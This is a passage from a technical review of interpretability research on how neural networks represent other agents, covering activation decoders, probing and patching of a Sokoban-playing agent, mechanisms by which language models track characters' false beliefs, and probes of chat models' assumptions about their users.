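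Decoders may also be unreliable. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA's released code and checkpoint did not reproduce the method. *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes that earlier decoders were trained and tested narrowly, and trains decoders on a wider range of tasks.

*Predictive Concept Decoders*, from Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), make the answers easier to check. An encoder, which doesn't receive the question, reduces each token's activations to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder receives only those concepts and the question, so a researcher can look up the concepts behind any answer. The two parts first train together on web text, with the decoder predicting the next words from the concepts. The decoder then learns to answer questions about the network's assumptions about its users. On two user attributes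 absent from the question-answering training, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA once the web-text training was long enough.

In one test, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether a model that had refused harmful requests was more concerned about the user or about itself. In about half the cases, the decoder mentioned legal liability, which the model itself rarely cites. A concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This makes it more likely that the decoder was reading something real, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show legal concerns caused the refusals.

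Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the main subject of the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, need no questions. One language model describes an activation vector in a few short paragraphs, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. They train together to minimise the reconstruction error, and their score is

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average vector).

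It starts at 0.3 to 0.4, after initial training on summaries written by another model, and reaches 0.6 to 0.8. The researcher doesn't have to guess in advance what the network might represent, and asks no leading question that could prompt an invented answer.

The descriptions still contain many false details. For instance, one description for a text about Korean history included a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more often true. To check a description, researchers can edit it, reconstruct a vector from each version and add the difference to the network's activations. In one test, changing the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the model's next line as intended about half the time. In another, changing "reward" to "penalty" had more effect than adding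 a random vector.

Decoders are therefore useful for suggesting what to look for. If a decoder's output describes a partner as wanting apples, the next step is to build a probe and a patching test for that preference.

### What a good result would show

As an invented example, suppose a network has played the fruit game with 40 partners, half wanting apples and half berries. Researchers train a linear probe on those games and test it on ten new partners, again evenly split. The probe predicts the right fruit 90 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe scores 60 per cent with control labels, which are shuffled among moves where the partner stood on the same square.

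The selectivity is 30 points. Since position predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicts the real ones, the activations must contain more about the partner's fruit than the partner's current square reveals. This also holds for unfamiliar partners, so the probe has not just memorised individuals. But it could be inferring the fruit from the partner's last few moves. A probe on the raw record of those moves would help to test this. Neither score measures whether the network uses the information.

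Next, the researchers take 100 pairs of games in which the board is the same but the partners want different fruit. They swap the activations within each pair along the directions they found, and in 72 pairs the network opens the gate they predicted from the swap. Swaps of the same size along random directions do this in 4 pairs. With 100 trials, the plausible ranges are roughly 63 to 80 per cent and 2 to 10 per cent, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for the difference. General disruption isn't either, because the random swaps disturb the network by the same amount. The network's choice of gate therefore depends on something in the directions the researchers found.

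The directions might instead encode the network's own decision to open the apple gate, which would produce the same 72 successes. The researchers could test this by swapping the positions of the two gates after the exchange. If the network then goes to the apple gate's new position, the directions probably encode the fruit and not a planned movement. The 28 failures might occur because the network keeps a second copy of the information about the fruit, because the directions capture only part of that information, or because the network uses another rule in some games.

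### A plan that researchers read and then changed

Two studies of the puzzle game Sokoban carried out most of this sequence on a real agent. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network that learned from reward and had no built-in planning procedure. It performed three rounds of internal computation before each move.

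*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave each square two labels based on what the agent did later: the direction from which it next stepped onto the square, and the direction in which it next pushed a box off it. Each label had five possible values, four directions and "never". Each layer had 32 activations per square, so a linear probe needed only 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan the probes decoded became more accurate as the network kept computing.

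The team then tried to change the agent's plan in levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded 56, 73 and 81 per cent of the time at the three layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent for random vectors.

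The random vectors did surprisingly well, and some did much better than others, so the gap would be hard to judge without them. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used the same kind of agent on hard, computer-generated levels. There they needed a more precise edit than adding the probe's vector. For a probe with weights p, they made the smallest change that raised its score to a chosen level α:

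h_new = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p).

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Their results show how little a probe's accuracy can reveal about what the network uses. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that allows for rare labels.)

| What the probe reads | F1 score (%) | Edits that changed the action as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 |
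| Direction the agent will walk | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The probes for the next box and the agent's direction predict their labels about equally well, but editing either has little effect, and only edits to the box directions have a strong one. The success rate rises to 82.5 per cent if the researchers try all three alternative directions and count a success when any of them works without getting a box stuck. The agent often did not follow edits that would have made the puzzle unsolvable, and it usually returned to a better plan if the edits stopped.

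The two studies seem to disagree about how well edits can change the agent's walking direction. Bush and colleagues had great success, but their levels offered a clear alternative route and they edited the activations for several squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only those for the current square, and suspect that the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. So the size of a causal effect depends on the edit and the situation as well as on the network.

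### From the agent's own plan to another agent's

Sokoban has no other agents to model, so both studies concern the agent's own plan. The methods also apply to models of other agents, but the experiments need to change.

The labels would come from the other agent's goal or later behaviour. In a game, the two agents' later actions are usually related. If the network opens the apple gate whenever its partner wants apples, a probe for the partner's goal may be detecting the network's own next action instead. Researchers therefore need situations in which the same partner goal calls for different responses, like the swapped gates above, and partners that the network has not encountered. The comparison with raw input has to include the partner's past moves, since a single picture of the board may not reveal the partner's goal.

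Changing the agent's plan in Sokoban changes what it does, but a partner keeps behaving as before when researchers edit the network's estimate of its goal. They therefore need to test whether the network's own response changes appropriately. The partner may contradict the edit within a few moves. If the network then returns to its original response, it may simply be learning from what it sees, so the researchers need to record how quickly that happens.

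Cannell suspects that minds use themselves as a template for others, so a further test should check whether the network represents its partner's goal separately from its own. In a game where the network also collects fruit, editing its representation of the partner's goal should change how it treats the partner but not which fruit it chooses. If both change, the network may be using the same goal representation for itself and others.

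### When a flexible search finds too much

Alignment search chooses the subspace that gives the best result, so it might succeed even if the network doesn't follow the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that can use arbitrarily complicated transformations of the activations can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough transformation can carry out the algorithm itself.

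They also showed this in practice with language models whose weights were still random. Flexible searches reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". A random network cannot do this task, so the search must have supplied the solution.

The standard method avoids this result by searching only linear transformations. A linear search may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network also helps. If it finds an equally good match there, the original match is not evidence of what the network learned. For agent models, researchers should also fit the subspace on some partners and score it on others, and check whether a plausible wrong algorithm scores as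 well.

### When a single edit shows too little

Most patching experiments change one decision and do not track its later effects. In a repeated game, both players base their later choices on a history that includes that decision, so a small effect can grow or disappear.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and exchange a non-binding message before each round. They found a direction in the activations that separated messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. They balanced the examples by the partner's last move so that the direction would not simply encode that move. Then they removed the direction at every choice and measured the effects as the games continued.

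In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the direction at layer 22 made a player switch actions in 70 per cent of rounds, up from 6 per cent. Each choice remained confident, so someone looking at one decision at a time might have missed that the model now kept alternating. Adding the direction for a single decision had a clear effect from about layer 18 onwards, but removing it throughout the game increased switching only from layer 20, and had no significant effect at layer 28 in either of the two models tested.

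The experiment did not test random directions in continued play, so removing another direction of the same kind might also have caused switching. The two types of message also recommended different actions, so it is unclear what the direction represents. A better test would run each game twice from the same starting point, with and without the edit, and then repeat this with random directions of the same size. For agent models, the test should also record the partner's responses, because the network reacts to them.

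### A common standard

The evidence on agent models comes from experiments with very different controls, so it helps to fix what a few words mean.

| Term | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Readable | A simple probe works on unfamiliar agents and beats both control labels and a probe on the raw input |
| Used | Editing the information changes the network's output as predicted, much more often than random edits of the same size |
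| Used in continued play | The predicted change also appears when the edited network keeps interacting, again compared with random edits |

By this standard, partner speed can be read from the Overcooked agents only in a weaker sense, because the probes were trained and tested on the same partners. The chess skill vector has stronger support because it changed the results of whole games, but this does not show how much a random vector of the same size would have changed them. An agent model could pass all three tests and still represent only a partner's next move.

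## How language models track what others believe

Some of the most detailed work on agent models concerns the beliefs of characters in short stories. A belief is harder to represent than a partner's speed or a chess player's rating, because it can differ from what the story says is true. To predict what a mistaken character will do, a network must represent both what is true in the story and what the character believes, and have some way of using the right one.

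### The false-belief task

Psychologists developed the standard test of tracking others' beliefs in the 1980s for young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from their own knowledge says the box.

Language models now pass many tests of this kind, but their training text contains many similar stories, so they could be remembering how such stories go. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on deliberately awkward stories fell to 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, both models from 2024. Human adults sometimes fail altered versions too, so mistakes don't prove that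 a model can't track beliefs. Researchers have therefore looked at what happens inside the models.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) provided early evidence that a character's beliefs can be decoded from a language model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained probes to predict whether Noor would believe the statement and whether it was actually true.

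The probes read the outputs of individual attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes which earlier positions in the text to read from and what to copy from them. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but on a small group in the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 80 per cent.

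Zhu and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the model's activations. Without this edit, the model answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the character's belief was true, and 33 per cent when it was false. Adding the direction for "true for the character" made no useful difference. Adding the direction for "true for the character and false in reality" raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66 per cent, while a random direction left it at 33. Accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85 per cent, so part of the gain may come from a general push towards answers that contradict reality. On questions about what the character would do next, the edit raised accuracy on false beliefs only from 30 to 41 per cent.

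So the network uses some of this information. But the experiment doesn't show how the network works out what Noor believes, or why the direction that mattered was the one for a mismatch between belief and reality.

### One story, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole computation for a simpler kind of story:

Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Bob believe the bottle contains?

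The prompt tells the model that characters know only what they did or saw, and to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The answer here is "beer", but it would be "unknown" if the question were about Bob and the cup.

A language model reads from left to right and cannot tell which question will come at the end. It would be wasteful to work out every possible answer in advance. Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, instead labels the parts of the story so that it can find them later:

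1. **Ordering.** The network gives each character, object and drink a label for its place in the order. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. The labels for characters and objects have their effect at those words in layers 20 to 34.
2. **Binding.** It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where it also keeps beer's own label, "first drink". This information is in place in layers 33 to 38.
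3. **Asking.** When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network copies their labels to the last position in the prompt, by about layer 34.
4. **Finding the label.** Attention matches the labels at the last position with the same labels at "beer", and fetches "first drink". The last position carries this label in layers 34 to 52.
5. **Finding the word.** Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses "first drink" to find the word "beer" and copies it to the last position as the answer.

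Prakash and colleagues call steps like the last two *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a reference, much as a cloakroom attendant puts one copy of a ticket on a coat and gives the other to its owner. One copy, the *address*, is stored with the information to be retrieved, which is called the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, is at a later position, where the model uses it to find the payload. In step 4 the payload is the label "first drink", and in step 5 it is the word "beer".

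Ordinary attention can do the matching. If h is the list of activations at a position, a head computes a query from the last position and a key from each earlier one:

query = W_Q h_last, key = W_K h_earlier

attention to the earlier position ∝ exp(query · key / √d),

where d is the length of the query. A pointer and its address produce a query and a key that point in similar directions, so the head attends mostly to that position. It then copies W_V h_earlier, which contains the payload. The W's are matrices that the network learned in training.

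### Tests that predict a surprising answer

The team tested each step by patching, using 80 pairs of stories for which the model had answered the questions correctly. Their best test used a prediction that neither story in a pair would suggest.

Suppose the first drink in the original story is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer to what Carla believes her cup contains is "coffee". In the other story, Carla and her cup come first and she pours tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the word itself had reached that position. But copying them at layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", because the activations carried over "first drink", which is beer in the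 original story.

General disruption would hardly produce "beer" so reliably, which makes this more convincing than a patch that merely carries over the other story's answer.

In another test, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences without changing their words. They then swapped the activations at each drink with those at the same drink in the reversed story. This changed the ordering labels for "beer" but not the word itself. The model switched to the other drink, most reliably when the researchers patched layers 33 to 38.

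A third test changed the labels at the characters and objects. This changed the model's answer only if the researchers also froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, both copies of the labels changed together and still matched, so the model found the original drink.

### Adding what a character can see

The task becomes harder when the story continues, "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the network uses another lookback in this case. At the sentence about visibility, the network creates a label for who can see whom, and it later uses that label to fetch information about the character being watched.

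Patching the visibility sentence alone changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer positions alone worked only after layer 31. Neither patch was enough alone between those ranges, but patching both places together worked from layer 10 onwards. A lookback would produce this pattern, since changing only one copy of a label would stop the copies from matching. The researchers could not determine exactly what the network fetches, but their best guess is the ordering label of the character being watched.

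The same steps appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and at similar layers in preliminary tests on BigToM, the set of stories that Zhu and colleagues used. Accuracy varied considerably between models. Llama-3-70B correctly answered 95 per cent of the questions without visibility sentences and 92 per cent of those with them, while Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 72 and 31 per cent. With three characters, the three models analysed could still answer the questions without visibility sentences, but none could reliably answer those with them.

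Ordering labels are only one way that networks find information. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two others. A network can search directly for the group that contains the queried word, such as "Bob", or it can use a pointer that comes from the answer word and leads back to it. The models discussed above may rely more on these two methods in longer texts.

### Where the model keeps belief and reality apart

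In the restaurant story, no character has a false belief, because each one either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies cases where a belief conflicts with the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

Alignment search found a small subspace that controls which colour the model gives as Anna's belief.

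The researchers tested whether the network handles beliefs stated in the text the same way as beliefs it has to infer. An inferred belief came from a story in which Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. They trained a subspace on one kind of belief and measured how well it controlled the other kind, as a fraction of its effect on the kind it was trained on. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, this fraction was 0.74 to 0.97. In one instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on stated beliefs reached only 0.47 on inferred ones, while one trained on inferred beliefs reached 0.89 on stated ones.

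The network seems to represent stated and inferred beliefs in much the same place, but it puts them there differently. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the inferred belief changed in about 99 per cent of cases. Adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed a stated belief. Steele and colleagues suggest that the network writes a stated belief in directly and uses a lookback for an inferred one.

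This subspace holds a colour, whether that colour is the real one or the one Anna believes is real, so it is not specific to beliefs. The researchers call it a *value slot*. A subspace trained on answers about Anna's belief moved answers about reality by 89 to 95 per cent of its own range, and transfer in the opposite direction was similar.

A second subspace, at the end of the question, selects whether the model reports a belief or reality. The researchers call it a router. To test it, they took activations from a different context, for instance one in which somebody believes that a hat is green, and inserted the router part into a question about the cup. The bare prompt "The cup is" normally produced the real colour, red. With the belief setting inserted, the model answered "blue", the colour the character believed the cup to be, every time and never "green". The patch therefore changed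 whose version of the cup the model reported without carrying over the hat's colour.

A matching selector for reality did the opposite. The two selectors were nearly perpendicular, and neither had much effect when used in place of the other. Removing the belief selector from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed almost nothing. This meets the standard for showing that a network uses the information, at least for the test sentences, which came from a few templates. One secondary control failed on the Qwen models, perhaps because the transplanted activations were slightly unnatural.

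As with the Sokoban agent, probing did not reliably show which information the network used. At the colour word, a linear probe could classify perfectly whether the colour described a belief or reality, but the subspace that controlled the answer at that position did not distinguish the two.

Between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), models across five families became reliable at inferring what characters believed from what those characters could see. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87 per cent, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter acted last, so it was partly repeating the latest colour. The three models with 7 billion parameters did well in either order.

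### Beliefs, paintings and computer programs

In a companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether the selector works for beliefs only. A cup can also be blue in a painting, in a film, yesterday, or if things were different. They trained a subspace to control one of these cases and tried it on the others. It transferred at 0.71 to 0.89 across three families of models with about 3 billion parameters, and belief was not clearly separate from the rest. (These small models could do the task because the text states the beliefs outright.)

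They also found that, in a task where an object's colour determines who receives it, one subspace controlled the colour the model reported and another controlled the recipient. The task involved no beliefs, but the result suggests a risk for extraction. Researchers who find the part of a network that produces its answer to "What does Anna think?" may not have found the part it uses to predict what she will do.

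Sahin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about general machinery by a different route. They compared three kinds of problem in Qwen2.5-14B:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves to Juniper Lane. She either misses the move or watches it. Where would she go to find the truck?
- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck before or after it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
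- **Python code.** A program makes a list called b from a list called a, then changes an item in a. If b is a copy, it keeps the old value. If b is just another name for a, it has the new one. What is in b?

All three concern whether something still shows the old state or reflects the change, but only the first involves a mind.

The researchers patched each of the network's 1,920 attention heads in turn, at the last position in the prompt, and scored it by

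score = (answer gap after patching) − (answer gap before patching).

The answer gap is the network's raw score, or *logit*, for the predicted new answer minus its logit for the original one. Adding 1 to the gap multiplies the odds of the new answer over the original one by about 2.7.

To isolate the mismatch between belief and reality, the experiment used pairs of stories in which Alice believes the truck is on Elm Avenue. In the first story, she misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the second, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. Patching a head's output from the second story into the first should make no difference if the head carries only the answer. If the head instead carries the information that Alice's belief is up to date, the patch should push the model's answer to Juniper Lane, which is wrong in both stories.

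These heads were concentrated in layers 29 to 35. A largely different group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When both the mismatch and the answer changed, the sum of the two sets of scores predicted the combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. The same held in a second model, Gemma-2-27B.

The mismatch heads were similar in all three kinds of problem. With negative scores set to zero, the correlations between scores across all the heads were 0.90 for belief and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for belief and photographs. The scores on belief problems were therefore more similar to those on Python list problems than to those on photograph problems, even though the belief and photograph stories were about the same events.

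Similar heads might still carry different information, so the team selected 22 mismatch heads and shifted their outputs along directions estimated from each kind of problem. The table shows the effect on belief questions beyond that of random directions of the same size.

| Source of the direction | Shift towards the other answer (logits) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | +23.2 |
| Beliefs | +20.9 |
| Python code | +15.6 |

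On belief questions, the photograph direction worked slightly better than the belief direction, even though the researchers had estimated the belief direction from those same questions. Transfer to the other problems was weaker. On photograph questions, the belief direction had 68 per cent of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had 23 per cent. The signal is therefore partly shared across kinds of problem.

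The researchers also edited a single direction at layer 41, just before most of the retrieval heads, to test what the mismatch signal does. The edit moved those heads' attention between the truck's old and new locations. Undoing the change in the heads' queries reversed 21 per cent of the effect on the logits in false-belief stories and 58 per cent in true-belief stories, compared with 5 and 7 per cent for other heads. The model's answers changed less than its attention. Adding the mismatch direction in true-belief stories produced the outdated location 31 per cent of the time, but subtracting it in false-belief stories produced the current location only 5 per cent of the time. So redirecting attention is one part of how the model answers, and other parts can compensate.

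### Evidence for something specific to beliefs

A study with different methods suggests the opposite. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments. In one experiment, the system told Pythia-1B that somebody held a false belief, such as that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles. It then asked either what the person believed or what was true.

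Setting one attention head in layer 4 to zero cut accuracy on the belief questions from 86 to 34 per cent. Accuracy on the factual questions stayed at 71 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Removing three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100 per cent. Removing random heads changed little. Early in training, the model learned to report other people's beliefs, and it later learned to ignore those beliefs when asked about the facts.

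These heads clearly separate reported beliefs from facts, but the experiment compared beliefs only with facts. The head in layer 4 might help the network repeat whatever the text attributes to a source, including a photograph or a newspaper. Running the photograph questions with that head removed would help settle this.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, searched 20 models for individual activations that differed between stories about mental states and matched control stories about things like outdated photographs. Setting these activations to zero, up to 1 per cent of the total, lowered performance on theory-of-mind tests and on tests of implied meaning, such as irony. The drop was a little larger than when they zeroed the same number of activations that did not distinguish the stories (0.25 against roughly 0.19 on the scale of their statistical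 model).

Zeroing the activations had a similar effect on other tasks, including entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where in a text. The activations were chosen because they respond differently to minds, but they seem to help with something more general. The researchers acknowledge that the method is coarse, and zeroing so many activations at once can impair performance for unrelated reasons.

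Studies that steer models towards better answers provide less evidence than their results might suggest. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used steering to raise the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B on BigToM from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. Using probes for 45 mental activities, they found that activations linked to emotion rose most, while those linked to questioning and analysis fell. They conclude that emotional understanding drives the improvement. But the changes in activations may not have caused the better answers. BigToM questions also usually offer two options, and if these did, even the improved score is no better than guessing.

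Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, used conversations instead of stories. They inserted activations from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B into a second copy of each model, then asked the copy what the speakers believed, wanted and intended. In negotiations, the answers were most accurate with activations from the first few layers, where the story studies found little. This is probably because early layers still hold the wording of the conversation, so the second copy can work out the answer itself. Even with those layers, accuracy for beliefs was only 20 to 28 per cent. Training the early layers to produce better answers also improved the models' replies in negotiation and persuasion, but training changes the network, so this result gives little evidence of where the network stored such information before.

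### How the accounts fit together

The three detailed accounts look at different parts of the text, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

| Study | Where in the text | What the researchers found there |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Characters, objects, drinks, visibility sentence, end of prompt | Ordering labels, and pointers that find the answer |
| Steele and colleagues | The colour word and the end of the question | A slot for the value, and a selector for belief or reality |
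| Sahin and colleagues | End of prompt | Heads that register a mismatch, then heads that retrieve the answer |

The studies agree that the network leaves the content of a belief where it appeared in the text and fetches it when a question requires it. They also agree that a separate signal determines what to fetch. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their mismatch signal determines whether a lookback fetches the old or the current value. Steele and colleagues think their selector may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but say that showing the two are the same would require testing the attention computation directly.

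The selector and the mismatch signal are probably different. Suppose Alice watches the truck move, and the model is asked where she thinks it is. The question concerns her belief, so the belief selector should be active, but her belief is correct, so the mismatch signal should not be. All three groups studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so someone could test the selector and the signal on the same stories in the same model.

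A mismatch signal could also explain why steering Mistral-7B worked better with the direction that combined the character's view and reality than with the direction for the character's view alone. Zhu and colleagues may have found early evidence of the general mechanism that the later studies describe, though they did not test cases involving photographs or code.

### Why there may be no "model of Anna" to cut out

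Suppose researchers following Cannell's plan wanted to extract what a language model knows about Anna's belief that the cup is blue. Each of the parts found so far would give them something else:

- The value slot holds "blue", but it would hold the real colour just as readily.
- The ordering label identifies Anna as the first character. In the next story, the same label belongs to somebody else.
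- The selector tells the network to use the believed colour, and a similar one works for paintings and films.
- The mismatch heads register that something is out of date, including a list in a Python program.

None of these parts is specific to Anna. The network represents her belief only while the text about her is available and the parts process it together. A researcher who extracted one part would get a general mechanism with nothing to apply it to, much as extracting the skill setting from a chess model would leave the chess knowledge behind.

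Extracting the whole procedure is more plausible. The extracted procedure would take a text about Anna and return what she believes, but it would need many layers, the ability to find things in a text, and parts that the model also uses for photographs and code. Pruning everything else might not make the language model much smaller. The subspaces may also be less reusable than the procedure. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B seemed to use the same steps for BigToM as for their own stories, but the subspaces that carried the information differed considerably, so a subspace extracted using one set of stories might fail on another.

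These findings may not generalise far. The stories are a few sentences long and concern strangers, so the network does not need a lasting model of anyone. It may store much more about people who appear often in its training text. A language model can also look back at earlier words, so it can wait to work out what Anna thinks until that is needed. The recurrent agents in Overcooked cannot look back, and must carry whatever they need to know about a partner in their hidden state. An agent raised in one of Cannell's simulated worlds might therefore have a more compact and persistent model of other agents than a language model does, depending on how its memory works.

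The network may also have belief-specific parts that these methods have missed. Sahin and colleagues say that failing to find such a circuit does not show there is none. Their stories have only one character whose belief is in question and only two possible locations, so the network never has to distinguish one character's outdated belief from another's. Stories in which several characters hold different false beliefs would be a better test, because the network could no longer answer using only a general signal that something is out of date.

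## What chat models represent about their users

Unlike the invented characters in the false-belief stories, the user of a chat model is a real person who may talk to it for hours, and the best answer often depends on who is asking. Users are also closer than Noor or Carla to the people whose values Cannell wants a successor to serve.

A network could represent different kinds of things about a user. Suppose a retired nurse shows a chatbot a poem she has just finished. Her age is a trait, and her hope that the chatbot will admire the poem is a momentary intention. She may also have a standing preference for short answers and value honesty more than comfort. The network's estimate of any of these could be wrong and still affect its replies, so a probe that reads the estimate perfectly may reveal little about the nurse.

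### Reading a user's traits

In 2024, a team at Harvard University trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of one open chat model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. Editing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's answers, and the team built a dashboard that showed people what the probes read about them. In a talk about the work, Viegas (2024) reported 97 per cent accuracy for the direction that separates upper from lower socioeconomic status. She also worried that the probe, which classes a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, may be responding only to the name of the car. The network might then have "a word model" instead of a model of the user.

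The team later extended the work to several open chat models in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Real conversations labelled with users' traits are scarce, so the researchers had ChatGPT and LLaMa play users of different ages, genders, incomes and education levels. They measured how these traits changed the models' activations, and then how editing the activations changed the answers to 120 requests. The edits had the same effects as stating the trait in the conversation. When the researchers gradually raised the user's status in the model's representation, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

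Without further training, the probes also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5 per cent accuracy.

High accuracy does not show that the network has worked out anything about the person, though. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the same property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it:

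share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor is 0.95 and the ceiling is 0.99, a probe that scores 0.97 has recovered only half of what the network could have added. Garg computed floors from the input text alone for four well-known probing studies, including one on the demographics of language models' users. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A probe's high accuracy on users' traits is therefore not enough to establish that the network has a user model, though it may have one.

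The edits are better evidence because they change the answer without changing the wording of the prompt. But a direction that only represents whether luxury goods have come up could also raise the price of what the model suggests. Researchers could test this by comparing "I own a Rolls-Royce" with "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce", which mention the same car but suggest different users. Even a representation of the user's wealth would capture only a trait, which would help predict what the user can afford but be much less useful for predicting what they want.

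### When the guess and the person differ

The Harvard team's labels described the users themselves, whether real or role-played. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research group Transluce instead studied what the model assumed about its users, which *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* calls the model's revealed belief. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the answer reveals an assumption that the user lives in Japan. The researchers generated multiple answers to each prompt, had another language model judge which trait each answer assumed, and averaged the judgments.

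The researchers built their training data from 80 kinds of attribute, such as how often the user exercises. In each example, a system prompt, which gives the model background before the user writes, hinted at the attribute. The user then asked something that depended on it, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept an example only if the model's answers fitted the hint, and did so better than its answers without the hint. They kept about a fifth of 399,000 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B and about a quarter of 422,000 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the training examples show the models when they respond most to such hints.

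They then trained a LatentQA decoder on these examples, giving it activations only from the user's message so that it could not read the hint in the system prompt. They held out six attributes from training, including gender and age group, and also tested the decoder on two other datasets. In the first, a short self-description hinted at the user's gender, country, occupation or religion, for example by mentioning a taste for a Korean stew. The model then wrote a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user. The second, PRISM, contains real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey.

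On PRISM, the decoder for the smaller model matched people's reported gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the survey answers did. The decoder therefore matched the model's belief about a person's gender more often than the gender the person reported, which is what Choi and colleagues wanted. For Cannell's proxy, the decoder would also need to be right about the person.

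For the larger model, the decoder matched reported gender only 47 per cent of the time. Asking the model directly did much worse, matching 26 per cent of the time with open questions and 6 per cent with multiple choice, perhaps because the model avoids naming a user's gender. Direct questions often worked well for less sensitive attributes.

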